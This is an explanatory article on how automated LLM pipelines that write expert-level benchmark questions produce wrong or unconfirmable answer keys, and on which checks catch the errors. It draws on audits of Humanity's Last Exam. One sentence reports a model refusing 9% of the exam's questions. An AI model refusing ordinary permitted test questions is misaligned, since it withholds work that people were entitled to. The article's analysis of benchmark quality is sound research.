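# How automated pipelines that write expert-level benchmark questions go wrong, and which checks catch the errors

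## What these pipelines do and what a sound question needs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. The models here are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each item in a benchmark consists of one question, its recorded answer (the answer key), its sources and any explanation of how to reach the answer. Academic benchmarks mostly use two formats. In a multiple-choice item the model picks one of several options, and in an exact-match item it has to produce a short answer, such as a number or a name, that agrees with the key.

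Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 such items in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. Many curation pipelines, the automated question-writing systems described below, apply the same test, so audits of this exam are relevant to them even though people wrote every question. In those audits, experts disputed a fair number of the answers.

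Marking the exam consists of comparing each response with an answer key. For example, the answer to one question is the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Because models phrase their answers in different ways, the organisers had another LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, do the comparison. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their paper in *Nature*, includes the instructions they gave it. The judge must pick out the final answer, allow a small margin on numerical problems, and decide whether the answer matches the key. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The rule is sensible, since a judge that tried to solve every question would add mistakes of its own, but it also prevents the judge from correcting the key. When the key is wrong, which is called a key error, a model loses the mark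 for solving the problem correctly and gains it for repeating the question-writer's mistake.

### Why agents now write the questions

When the exam appeared in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search and o1 did not. Tools probably explain only a small part of the increase. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web digest of Anthropic's model card, lists an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much, they account for about eight points out of 66. Other models scored between o1 and Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the organisers' testing. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in June 2026 in tests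 by Artificial Analysis, despite refusing 9% of the questions, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

High scores also make errors in the answer key matter more. If, for illustration, 5% of the keyed answers were wrong, a solver who answered every question correctly would score about 95%. Nobody would notice this limit when the top score was 8%, but at 74%, about five of the remaining 26 points would be out of reach for anyone who answered correctly.

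Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the wearing-out of benchmarks into a small formal model. They write an item's power to tell models apart as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty and $c$ is the capability of the best models. The term $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and stands for exposure: how far the item has leaked into training data, or how far developers have tuned their systems to questions like it. The function $\phi$ is a curve with a single peak at zero. An item far easier than the frontier is useless for comparison because every strong model gets it right, and an item far harder is useless because every model gets it wrong. As $c$ rises, the useful items are the ones that only a few people can write, and Esposito and Zhang take the cost of writing them to climb ever more steeply. That steepness is an assumption of the model and not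 something they derive, though they also document a pay premium for this kind of judgment, using data on more than a thousand professionals from the platform micro1.

Humanity's Last Exam gives some idea of the labour and money a hard benchmark takes. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong. About 13,000 questions went on to human review, and 2,500 reached the public set. The organisers offered co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes, which is $200 per public question, not counting contributors' and reviewers' time. Models' scores on the benchmark stayed low for less than two years.

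This is why agents are appealing. Agents are LLMs that work through a task in many steps, use tools and pass work to one another. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question's difficulty comes only from the quality of the expert who writes it. A team that builds a pipeline is betting that difficulty can also come from combining facts that experts have already published and that are each easy to state but hard to find together.

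### From papers to a finished question

A curation pipeline is a sequence of automated steps, mostly run by LLM agents, that turns documents into benchmark questions and answers. Designs differ, and some return to earlier steps, but the work runs roughly in this order: pick sources, extract facts, combine them, write the question and answer, filter for difficulty, check, review, and release.

Suppose the builders collect two source papers. In paper A, microbiologists show that a bacterium, strain H12, breaks down the solvent toluene with three enzymes, P, Q and R, and that only Q still works at 90 °C. In paper B, another group works out the structure of enzyme Q and finds a manganese ion in its active site, the pocket where the reaction happens. Paper A doesn't mention metals, and paper B doesn't mention heat. Real collections are much larger. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over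 scientific figures and text, was built from a collection of 800 papers from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *PNAS* and similar journals.

An LLM now reads the papers and extracts facts, ideally keeping the passage that each fact came from. Here it records that Q is the only one of the three enzymes that works at 90 °C, and that Q has manganese in its active site. The *Sci-MMR* pipeline stores such facts in an "argument graph", which links figures to the evidence in them, to background knowledge and to the claims that rest on both. Information can be lost even before the LLM reads the papers, because ordinary text extraction often loses layout and figures. *PaperArena* (2025), a test of agents that search the scientific literature, therefore parses each paper with its structure intact.

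The two facts meet at enzyme Q, so the pipeline can join them there. It starts from a plain question, "Which metal ion sits in the active site of enzyme Q?", and puts a description in place of the name:

> Strain H12 breaks down toluene with three enzymes. Which metal ion is in the active site of the only one that still works at 90 °C?

The answer key is "manganese". The question has two hops, which are steps that each need a separate fact, usually from a separate source. A solver has to identify enzyme Q from the description, and then get from enzyme Q to manganese.

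Pipelines divide the writing in different ways. *Agents-K1* (2026) has one LLM do nearly everything in a single pass. The LLM receives the text of a paper, cut off at a fixed length, and must return five records, each with a question, an exact answer, a chain of key facts, excerpts from the source and a map of how the things in the question relate. *ActuBench* (2026), which covers actuarial problems, splits the job among LLM roles. One drafts the item, another writes three wrong options, and a third verifies both. In *Autodata* (2026), a "challenger" agent reads a computer-science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric (a weighted list of points for marking longer responses). First drafts tend to be clumsy. *PaperArena* had to reword questions that opened with phrases like "According to Table 3" to remove the clue and make them questions a researcher might plausibly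 ask.

The next step is the difficulty filter, which keeps only items that chosen models fail. Suppose three models try a question without the papers, and two answer zinc and one answers iron. If none of them matches the answer key, the item stays. It would also stay if the key were wrong and one of their answers were right.

Then the pipeline checks its own work. For the manganese question, a checking agent would check whether the passage from paper A identifies enzyme Q and no other, whether the passage from paper B names manganese, and whether the two together answer the question. When the verifier in *ActuBench* rejects an item, the drafting model gets one attempt to repair it, and the verifier checks it again. The *Agents-K1* validation covers whether every field has content, whether the format is correct, whether the answer is faithful to the paper, and whether the chain of facts is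 sufficient. A few lines of code can find an empty field, but judging whether a chain of facts is sufficient requires understanding the chemistry. The quality verifier in *Autodata* looks for questions that give away their answers, questions that need only recall where they should need reasoning, and badly formed rubrics. The paper's summary of that role does not mention checking whether the reference answer is true.

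Some teams then add human review. *Sci-MMR* first uses an LLM to score each draft on an eight-part quality rubric, which stopped 17% of the drafts that had reached it. The team revises the failed drafts and scores them again. *Sci-MMR* states that automated filtering "cannot verify whether a task's argument is scientifically sound", so domain experts make the final check on the benchmark, which ended up with 235 tasks. The manganese question could have a scientific flaw of this kind. An enzyme chemist might notice that the crystals in paper B grew in a manganese-rich solution, so the ion in the structure may not be the one the enzyme carries in the living cell. Comparing the question with its passages would not catch this, because paper B does name manganese. The reviewer could fix the question by asking about the metal "in the published crystal structure".

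Finally, the builders release the set, and its questions become less reliable as a test over time. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set, held back to check whether a model has merely adapted to the public one. According to the digest *Humanity's Last Exam*, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with web access, it blocked known pages that discuss the exam and counted an answer as incorrect if the model had fetched it from such a page anyway.

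### Five conditions for a sound item

A pipeline can complete all of these steps and still produce a bad question. A question is sound when its answer is true, its wording allows only one answer, a competent person can check that answer, the cited passages entail it, and answering takes the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A question can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other four.

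Truth and entailment are the easiest pair to confuse. A passage entails a claim if the truth of the passage would guarantee the claim, so a false passage can entail a false answer. Suppose paper B reported manganese because of a misreading of the data, and a published correction later identified the ion as iron. If the item still records manganese, the cited passage entails the recorded answer, but that answer is false. An answer can also be true without being entailed by the cited passage. Suppose manganese is correct, and any chemist can find it in a public database of structures, but the passage states only that enzyme Q "requires a metal ion". Responses would still be marked correctly, but someone verifying the item from its sources could not tell whether the recorded answer was well founded or right by luck.

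An item fails on uniqueness alone if it asks which metal ion activates enzyme Q and the key is manganese, but cobalt activates it too. The key is true and the source supports it, yet a model that correctly answers "cobalt" gets no credit, just as if the key were wrong. Uniqueness also depends on the question format. Humanity's Last Exam states that some of its multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so an answer can be unique within the list without being the only defensible one.

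A question fails on checkability if its source is the question-writer's own laboratory notebook, which records the manganese result plainly but which nobody else can open. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions from unpublished research. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* defends this choice as a way to test knowledge beyond what the internet already indexes, but concedes that outside reviewers often struggle to verify that knowledge. This trade-off has a serious drawback, because the question-writer may well be right but nobody else can check.

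The condition about skill fails when the manganese question comes with four options and manganese is the only metal among them. A solver can then answer it without either paper, even though the rest of the item is sound. A route to the answer that avoids the facts the question was meant to require is called a shortcut. Whether an item meets this condition also depends on what the benchmark is for. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to contain questions that a quick web search could not answer, and its organisers removed those that models with search tools found easy, so the manganese question might have been removed. *PaperArena* tests whether an agent can find the right papers and combine them, so searching is part of the skill it is meant to measure.

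## Choosing sources and extracting facts: how support becomes weak

An item can lose the support of its source before the pipeline writes a question. If the LLM extracts a fact that the passage doesn't fully support, any question built on that fact won't be fully supported either.

### Facts that go further than the passage

The sentences in this table are invented, but the errors are common ones.

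| What went wrong | Passage in the source | Fact the pipeline records |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing | "Compound K slowed tumour growth in mice at 50 mg per kilogram." | Compound K slows tumour growth. |
| A hedge is missing | "The structure suggests that manganese may take part in the reaction." | Manganese takes part in the reaction. |
| One result became a general fact | "Of the three enzymes we tested, only Q still worked at 90 °C." | Q is the only enzyme that breaks down toluene at 90 °C. |
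| A footnote is missing | A table lists Q as active at 90 °C, with the footnote "for the first two minutes only". | Q is stable at 90 °C. |

Any of the recorded facts might be true, but the passages don't guarantee them. The third is probably the most dangerous for a benchmark, because a question that asks which enzyme breaks down toluene at 90 °C without mentioning strain H12 may have several correct answers when the answer key lists only one.

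LLMs tend to make this kind of error when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and most of the errors were in that direction. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. These rates may not carry over to a current pipeline, because all of these models are now well behind the best available, and extracting one fact along with its source passage is a narrower task than writing a summary.

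Support weakens further when the pipeline turns a claim into a benchmark question. The solver doesn't have the paper, so the pipeline removes phrases like "in this study" to make the question make sense without it. Those phrases often limit the claim. When "in this study, drug A worked best" becomes "drug A is the most effective", a comparison of the few drugs one team tried becomes a claim about every drug.

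*PaperSearchQA* (2026) presents about 60,000 short-answer questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from the abstracts of biomedical papers, with a filter to remove phrases such as "this study". One sample question asks which gene is mutated in sickle cell anaemia, and the answer (HBB) is well established regardless of which abstract it came from. Another asks for the most effective drug for nerve damage caused by the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin. The answer key says duloxetine, which may well be right, but one abstract reporting one trial could hardly establish that it is the most effective.

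The paper acknowledges that a question written from one abstract may have other correct answers. For example, if an abstract reports that a mutation in gene X correlates with a disease, the pipeline may ask which gene mutation correlates with that disease. Another abstract may report the same for gene Y, but the LLM has seen only the first, so it cannot check whether X is the only correct answer. Expert reviewers found such cases to be rare, and the team built no elaborate safeguard against them. For later projects, the paper suggests dropping any category of question where the problem is common, or retrieving all the relevant papers and checking them for conflicts.

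*PaperSearchQA* also suggests that GPT-4.1's background knowledge may have kept it from writing some bad questions. This is plausible for well-known diseases, but such knowledge would help less with a frontier benchmark, whose builders look for obscure findings that the model knows little about.

Sometimes the LLM never receives the condition a fact depends on. The abstracts behind *PaperSearchQA* average 245 words including their titles, and abstracts often leave the exact dose or cell line to the methods section. Pipelines that read full papers can also lose the condition when a parser drops a footnote, or when the pipeline cuts the text off at a fixed length, as *Agents-K1* does. Comparing the recorded fact with the extracted text won't reveal the loss, because the condition is missing from both, so someone has to check the original page.

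### Second-hand findings

A pipeline can also read its source correctly and still extract a false fact, because scientific papers sometimes misreport one another. If it takes a fact from a review, or from the introduction of a research paper, it copies any mistakes there.

These mistakes are common. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that a medical text attributes to a cited work. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations contained an error and that 8.0% contained a major one, in which the claim seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, the writers stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome.

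Minor errors made up another 7.8%. In one case, a paper cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The mistake would matter very little to a reader of the paper, but an exact-match question that took the number of patients from it would have a wrong answer key.

The overall figure is rough. The underlying studies differ so much that the meta-analysis estimates a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. There is no sign of improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported 25.4%, but the newer analysis's method gives 17.0% for the same 28 studies, almost the same as the current figure. Where a study counted only references, the newer method allows for the fact that papers often cite the same reference more than once.

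A pipeline can easily miss another kind of error, the secondary quotation, in which a paper cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. Baethge and Jergas put secondary quotations at 5.3% and include them in the total, partly because a reader who follows the reference doesn't find the original claim there. Suppose a review states that enzyme Q contains manganese and cites paper B. If a pipeline records the review as its source, a check against the review's passage will succeed because the passage entails the answer, even if the review misreported paper B.

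*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) looked for this kind of drift across the research literature and calls it the "telephone effect". It compared papers that cite only an original work with papers that cite both the original and an intermediary paper that cites it. Papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average on the study's measure of fidelity to the original. The difference is small, but later papers reported the original more faithfully when the intermediary had done so, which fits the idea that authors pick up distortions from one another.

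The obvious remedy is to take each fact from the paper that produced it. Builders can also favour better sources, though the usual signals of quality are weak. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes biomedical questions for testing scientific agents. The pipeline ranks candidate papers mainly by how close their meaning is to the search term, with the journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite its articles) as a soft tie-breaker. In the misquotation data, journals with a higher impact factor had fewer errors, but the correlation was only about −0.25, which is too weak to justify using impact factor as much more than a tie-breaker.

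### Real links to the wrong paper

If a pipeline stores a citation with every fact, the easiest check is whether the link works, but a working link can lead to a source that doesn't support the fact. Jeong (2026) gives an example in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions that agents try to answer using ten search tools. One model's response gave the efficacy of a vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 as about 91% and cited an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The figure was roughly correct and the response named the right trial, but the identifier belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

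Jeong checked citations from three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, in two stages. The first stage tested whether each of 4,863 identifiers led to a record. An early version of this test overcounted invented citations more than tenfold because it treated a server's temporary refusal as a missing record. After this error was corrected, only about 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, had no record.

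In the second stage, GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract behind each working identifier and judged whether the paper supported the claim. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported their claims, 46.7% partly supported them, and 15.9% did not support them. Jeong calls this last group wrong-paper citations.

A benchmark item with a source like those in the middle group would also fail the condition, because a source that only partly supports a claim does not entail it. The body of the paper, which the judge did not read, may have fully supported some of the claims in this group.

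The 15.9% depends on who is judging. Claude Opus 4.7, a second judge from another developer, arrived at 10.6%. A person who was not a medical expert also read 50 citations, chosen to include many doubtful ones, and marked 6 as wrong, while GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus 11. The LLMs may be too strict, or the person may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. Domain experts have not yet settled which. The clear cases are not in doubt, since both LLMs flagged five of the six citations the person marked wrong.

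These figures describe agents answering questions, whereas a curation pipeline writes the answers. Jeong reports a more worrying figure for reference answers that an LLM wrote, with citations, for some of the benchmark's questions. Nearly all of the identifiers worked, but in about 74% of some 360 cases the cited paper did not support the claim. The second judge found nearly the same rate on a sample. Jeong therefore marks responses against a checklist for each question instead of using these answers as a key.

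A pipeline that starts from a passage can avoid part of this problem. Ordinary code can store the paper's identifier with the text when it first reads the file and carry it through each later step, so no LLM has to supply it from memory. This keeps each claim linked to the right paper, but the pipeline still needs a separate entailment check to catch claims that the passage no longer supports.

### The ampule question

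One question in Humanity's Last Exam shows several of these problems. It asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampule, which is how long a pharmacist may keep using it, counted from the time of puncture in a sterile environment. An ampule is a small sealed container, usually made of glass, that the pharmacist breaks open to draw out the dose. The answer in the key is one hour.

The question-writer based this on chapter 797, the standard for sterile preparations from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines in the US. In the explanation, the writer conceded that using an ampule immediately is best practice but maintained that the chapter allows one hour.

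FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, disagreed. It had audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions and judged that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published evidence. It read chapter 797 as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials but not to ampules, which the pharmacist must use at once, and an independent expert agreed.

State pharmacy rules on the same subject show how easy this mistake is to make. The first rule listed in the Iowa Administrative Code's *Utilization of single-dose and multiple-dose containers* (2007) limits opened or punctured "single-dose containers" to one hour in air less clean than ISO Class 5, a grade of very clean air. The second allows single-dose vials six hours if they stay in ISO Class 5 air. The third forbids storing opened ampules for any length of time, in any air.

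An ampule is a single-dose container, so anyone who reads only the first rule can reasonably extract the claim "an opened ampule may be used for up to one hour". Only the third rule shows that this claim is false. A pipeline that cuts documents into short passages could easily retrieve the first rule without the third, and a checker that compared the claim with the retrieved passage would find nothing wrong.

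The California Code of Regulations' *Single-Dose and Multi-Dose Containers; Limitations on Use* (2016) also reserves ampules for immediate use, but its wording is safer because it repeats the exception in the time limits, which cover any single-dose container "other than an ampule". Even if an LLM received only that part, the text would still exclude ampules.

Both states' rules also cast doubt on the key because their one-hour limit applies in air dirtier than ISO Class 5, and they allow six hours for a vial in ISO Class 5 air. If the question's "sterile environment" means ISO Class 5 air, one hour would be wrong under these rules even for a vial. The key is based on the USP chapter, not state law, so the rules don't establish that it is wrong, but they suggest that the question-writer may have left out two conditions, the type of container and the quality of the air.

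FutureHouse also pointed to a slide as a possible origin of the error. The slide is in the materials for a March 2019 meeting at the California State Board of Pharmacy, and it can give the impression that the one-hour limit covers ampules. It is unknown whether the question-writer saw it. The board's *Compounding Committee Report* (2019) records that members heard a presentation that month on proposed revisions to chapter 797. If the slide comes from that presentation, it is a second-hand account of a draft and a poor source for what the standard required.

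FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often reach the exam's answer through the same slide. A builder who tested the answer key with such a tool might therefore take matching answers as confirmation, even though both could come from one misleading page.

### Grading the evidence before writing

A pipeline can measure some of this weakness from the passages themselves before it writes any questions. *Tracing the Cascade* stores each fact as two things joined by a relation, such as "manganese activates enzyme Q", and grades the evidence for it as strong, medium or weak. Feng and colleagues use three signals.

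The first is the type of relation. Causal or directional relations such as "activates" and "inhibits" count as strong, loose ones such as "associated with" and "part of" count as weak, and most others are medium.

The second is a hedging score. The pipeline counts words such as "suggest", "may", "possibly" and "linked", and computes

$$h = \min(n/3,\ 1)$$

where $n$ is the number of hedging words. It does this for the supporting sentence and again for the whole surrounding passage, and keeps the higher score. A firm sentence in the middle of a cautious paragraph therefore doesn't pass as firm.

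The third signal is the number of separate documents or passages that support the fact, after removing duplicates.

A fact is strong only if its relation is strong, at least two documents or passages support it, and $h$ is below 0.34. It is weak if its relation is weak, if $h$ is 0.67 or more, or if it has no independent support. Everything else is medium. When a question joins two facts, the chain gets the rating of its weaker hop, so one weak relation makes the whole chain weak, however good the evidence for the other hop.

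Take the claim "manganese activates enzyme Q", and suppose the passage behind it reads:

> Manganese activates enzyme Q. This suggests that the metal may sit in the active site.

The relation is strong. The first sentence has no hedging words, but the passage has two, "suggests" and "may", so $h = 2/3 \approx 0.667$. That is too high for a strong grade and just under the cut-off for a weak one, so the grade is medium. A second supporting paper would not raise it, because a strong grade requires all three conditions.

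The grade then determines how the pipeline may use the fact. A fact graded medium can go into a question that asks whether the evidence supports a claim, but not into a two-hop question that asks for the end of a chain, which needs strong evidence at both hops. The grade also determines the wording, which directly addresses the problem of missing hedges. Weaker evidence gets a phrase like "suggests a reported association", and stronger evidence gets a flat statement.

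The grade in the example is arguably too low, since both hedges are about where the metal sits, not whether it activates the enzyme. Feng and colleagues accept such errors on purpose because they would rather understate the evidence than overstate it. The relation signal is cruder. "Manganese is part of the active site" would be rated weak however clear the crystal structure, because "part of" is on the weak list, while "activates" is rated strong even if the experiment was poor. Leaving out a condition such as "in mice" or "at 50 mg per kilogram" doesn't change the score either, because these phrases are not hedges. The Iowa rule about single-dose containers contains no hedging words.

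A shared error does the most damage when the pipeline counts supporting sources. Under the rule as written, two passages from the same paper can count as two sources. Separate documents are better, but they may not be independent either. If paper B misidentified the metal and two reviews repeated the result, the pipeline would find three supporting documents, and the false claim would look better founded than a true one that only one team had reported. The same would happen with the ampule if several websites had copied the one-hour limit from the slide.

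The pipeline would count sources more accurately if it traced each document back to where its evidence came from, so that paper B and the two reviews count as one source. But separate experiments can still share a flaw. If two laboratories both grew their crystals of enzyme Q in a manganese-rich solution, both could report the wrong metal, even though the pipeline would be right to count them as two sources.

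## Writing answers that someone else can confirm

An answer key can be wrong, or it can be impossible to confirm. If the key for the enzyme question were "zinc", a checker could open paper B and refute it. If the question instead asked which laboratory first suspected that enzyme Q contained a metal, and the key named one, the checker might find nothing that confirms or refutes it. Unconfirmable keys are harder to catch because no source refutes them. A search finds nothing whether the key is false, true but obscure, or true and written down somewhere the checker can't reach.

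Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* and could neither confirm nor repair 689 of its 2,500 items, about 28%, which they released as a separate "uncertain" set. They put an item in this set if settling it would require an unusual assumption, an authoritative outside reference, a resolution to a disagreement among experts, or knowledge that the reviewers lacked. Other specialists might be able to confirm some of these items, so the share that nobody could settle is probably lower than 28%.

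Wrong answers and uncertain answers also tended to occur in different subjects. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first round, reviewers judged 37% of the answers invalid and almost all the others valid. In engineering and the humanities, they judged fewer than 30% valid and marked most of the rest uncertain.

Statistical screening also finds wrong keys more easily than it finds items with no stable best answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ranked about 19,000 benchmark items by how strongly the better models' responses went against the key. Of the top 200, 95% had a wrong key. Items with no stable best answer mostly ranked lower, perhaps because strong models split between several defensible answers.

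### Why nobody can confirm some answers

Snakeflies, a small order of long-necked insects, provide real examples of most of these problems, and one of the exam's disputed questions is about them.

Words like "only", "first" and "never" make claims that also cover cases nobody has found. *New transitional fossil snakeflies from China illuminate the early evolution of Raphidioptera* reports that nobody has observed adults of one snakefly family, the Inocelliidae, feeding. A pipeline could easily turn this into "Which snakefly family does not feed as an adult?", which makes a much stronger claim. Anatomy might not settle it either. *Convergence of alimentary air inflation and adult non-feeding in insects* reports that an air-filled gut isn't enough to show that an adult insect doesn't eat, because insects that do eat sometimes have one. The pipeline can avoid the problem by asking what has been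 observed, with a question such as "In which family had nobody observed adults feeding, according to this paper?"

Superlatives contain the same kind of claim. The southernmost snakefly records in the Americas come from Chiapas, Mexico, but *Raphidioptera*, a German overview of the order (Aspöck and Aspöck, 2009), does not rule out isolated populations further south. Someone can look up the answer to a question about the southernmost record as of 2009, but not to one about where the southernmost snakeflies live.

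Other answers depend on a convention or an unstated parameter. Linnaeus briefly described a snakefly in 1735, but his first valid description under the rules of zoological naming dates from 1758. The question "When did Linnaeus first describe a snakefly?" therefore has two defensible answers unless the question-writer adds "validly, under the naming rules".

An exam question that Zhai and colleagues corrected has a similar gap. It concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up an LLM in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when one model plays both roles. The key was "less than 1", because different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. The corrected key is exactly 1, since the acceptance rate is

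$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

and the two probabilities are equal. That is right in theory, but a rate measured on a real chip could still fall slightly below 1, so the question needs the words "in exact arithmetic". Sometimes nobody can recover the missing condition, and then no rewording helps. The audit rules for *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university physics problems, removed the whole problem if a premise was missing.

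Questions about facts that change with time are easier to repair. Aspöck and Aspöck counted just under 225 known living snakefly species in 2009. Aspöck and Aspöck (2013), in *Woher kommen die Namen?*, listed 239. *The de novo genome of the Black-necked Snakefly (Venustoraphidia nigricollis Albarda, 1891)* gives 252. Each count was reasonable when it appeared, and a question that names the list and the year keeps its answer. Without the year, the answer key goes out of date but stays in use, because builders rarely revisit keys after release and other benchmarks copy them.

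Some builders choose recent facts so that models cannot have memorised them. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that bases its answers on facts published since the start of 2026. Recent news is prone to rumour, so an agent searches the web and labels each fact "credible", "not credible" or "unclear", and the pipeline keeps only the credible ones. Without the "unclear" label, the agent would have to accept or reject facts it could not confirm. Human reviewers checked 400 finished items and found that every answer followed from its evidence, but that about 6% of the evidence lists contained an error.

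Where the literature disagrees, a question can be fixed by stating whose view it asks about. For example, specialists had mostly considered alderflies the closest relatives of snakeflies, but by 2009 several analyses had placed snakeflies closest to a group containing both alderflies and lacewings. The answer key for "Which group is closest to snakeflies?" would then have depended on which paper the pipeline read. Adding "according to the 2009 overview" leaves only one correct answer.

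A dispute about definitions can be harder to fix. One question on the exam is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The keyed answer is oganesson, an element that exists only as a few atoms made in laboratories. FutureHouse objected that some chemists doubt oganesson is a noble gas, and that published figures for noble gases on Earth leave it out. Adding "naturally occurring" to the question would settle both objections but change the answer.

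Some answers are well documented, but in sources that few people can access. The builder can store the supporting sentence from a paywalled paper and an archived copy of a web page that may disappear. If an answer depends on unpublished data, the owner has to publish the data before others can confirm the answer, because rewording the question won't help. Search tools could then find the answer too.

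Finally, an answer may rest on one observation that nobody has repeated. Aspöck and Aspöck reared snakeflies of the species *Harraphidia laufferi* from eggs and were surprised to see a few become adults in August and September. Most wait until the following spring. If a pipeline recorded "late summer" as the season when this species becomes adult, it would present an exception as the rule. The question "In which species did Aspöck and Aspöck report a few individuals becoming adults in late summer?" is safe because its answer stays correct even if nobody repeats the observation.

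Most of these repairs turn a question about the world into a question about a document. This makes the answer checkable, but it also gives the solver a search clue and tests whether a model can find or remember a paper. That suits a literature-search benchmark such as *PaperArena*. If a benchmark is meant to test scientific knowledge, dropping the question may be better than adding "according to".

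### What adult snakeflies eat

The exam's snakefly question asks which food adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The options are nectar, māhoe pollen, fungus, karamū leaf tissue, tōtara aphids, both nectar and the aphids, or both the leaf tissue and the aphids. The answer key gives nectar. The question-writer says that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and rules out the pollen, leaf tissue and aphids because the plants in their names grow only in New Zealand, where nobody has ever found a snakefly.

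FutureHouse looked for reports of nectar feeding in the two living snakefly families and found none. It found a study in which Jepson and Head examined the stomachs of dead snakeflies and related insects and found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. It also found a review by Aldrich and Zhang that mentions nectar feeding in some lacewings, but not in snakeflies. FutureHouse concluded that a domain expert would find the answer key "widely contradicted" by these sources.

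It is fairer to call the key unsupported, because neither source rules out nectar. Stomach contents are weak evidence about liquid food. Devetak and Duelli found insect fragments, pollen and fungal spores in the guts of a European lacewing. They had to infer liquid food from these solids, and assumed that the lacewings had swallowed the pollen and spores while feeding on honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids excrete. Nectar might leave just as little trace in a snakefly's gut.

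The question's wording also makes the answer key almost impossible to refute. The question is about what someone has recorded, so a single overlooked paper would make "nectar" correct, and failed searches can't prove that no such paper exists.

A failed search is some evidence that no record exists, and how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a builder has 100 keys of this type, 70 of them supported by a record, and a search finds an existing record 80% of the time. The search will confirm 56 keys and find nothing for the other 14 supported keys or the 30 unsupported ones. Of the 44 unconfirmed keys, 14 are therefore true, or about a third. Treating every failed search as a refutation would wrongly reject those 14, while keeping all 44 would release 30 unsupported keys.

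The specialist literature on snakeflies makes it less likely that a well-known record of nectar feeding exists. Aspöck and Aspöck, who have written about 160 publications on the order, think that adults of the larger family are probably all predators. They suggest that adults of the Inocelliidae may eat nothing, or only pollen and perhaps plant juices. Nectar could count as a plant juice, but their suggestion is a guess about diet, not a record of feeding.

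The explanation also has a weakness, because "nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand" is a claim of absence. People released snakeflies there in the early twentieth century to control pests, although the insects never became established. Probably nobody watched one eat an aphid on a tōtara tree, but geography alone doesn't rule it out. If someone did, and the nectar papers also exist, the right option would be "nectar and the aphids".

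Rewording can't fix this key unless someone produces one of the papers. A builder who wanted to keep the topic could ask which prey Aspöck and Aspöck name as the favourite of adults in the larger family. The answer is aphids, which anyone can confirm in the overview.

### How the answer format matters

*Humanity’s Last Exam* is 24% multiple choice, with at least five options per question, and the rest is exact match.

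An exact-match answer needs a list of equivalent forms to accept. For the enzyme question, "manganese" and "Mn" clearly match, but the builder has to decide whether to accept a response that gives the ion the wrong electric charge. A judge model can allow for differences in phrasing, but it cannot determine how much detail the question-writer intended. Zhai and colleagues' definition of a valid answer covers the unit, the format and the set of acceptable equivalents as well as the value.

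Numerical answers usually need a tolerance for rounding and measurement error, but builders shouldn't use it to make up for a missing date or convention. A tolerance of 5% around 239 snakefly species accepts anything from 228 to 250, which includes many counts that appear in no list and excludes the later count of 252. A count from a named list needs no tolerance. If the answer comes from a calculation, running code can check the arithmetic, but not whether the question states every condition.

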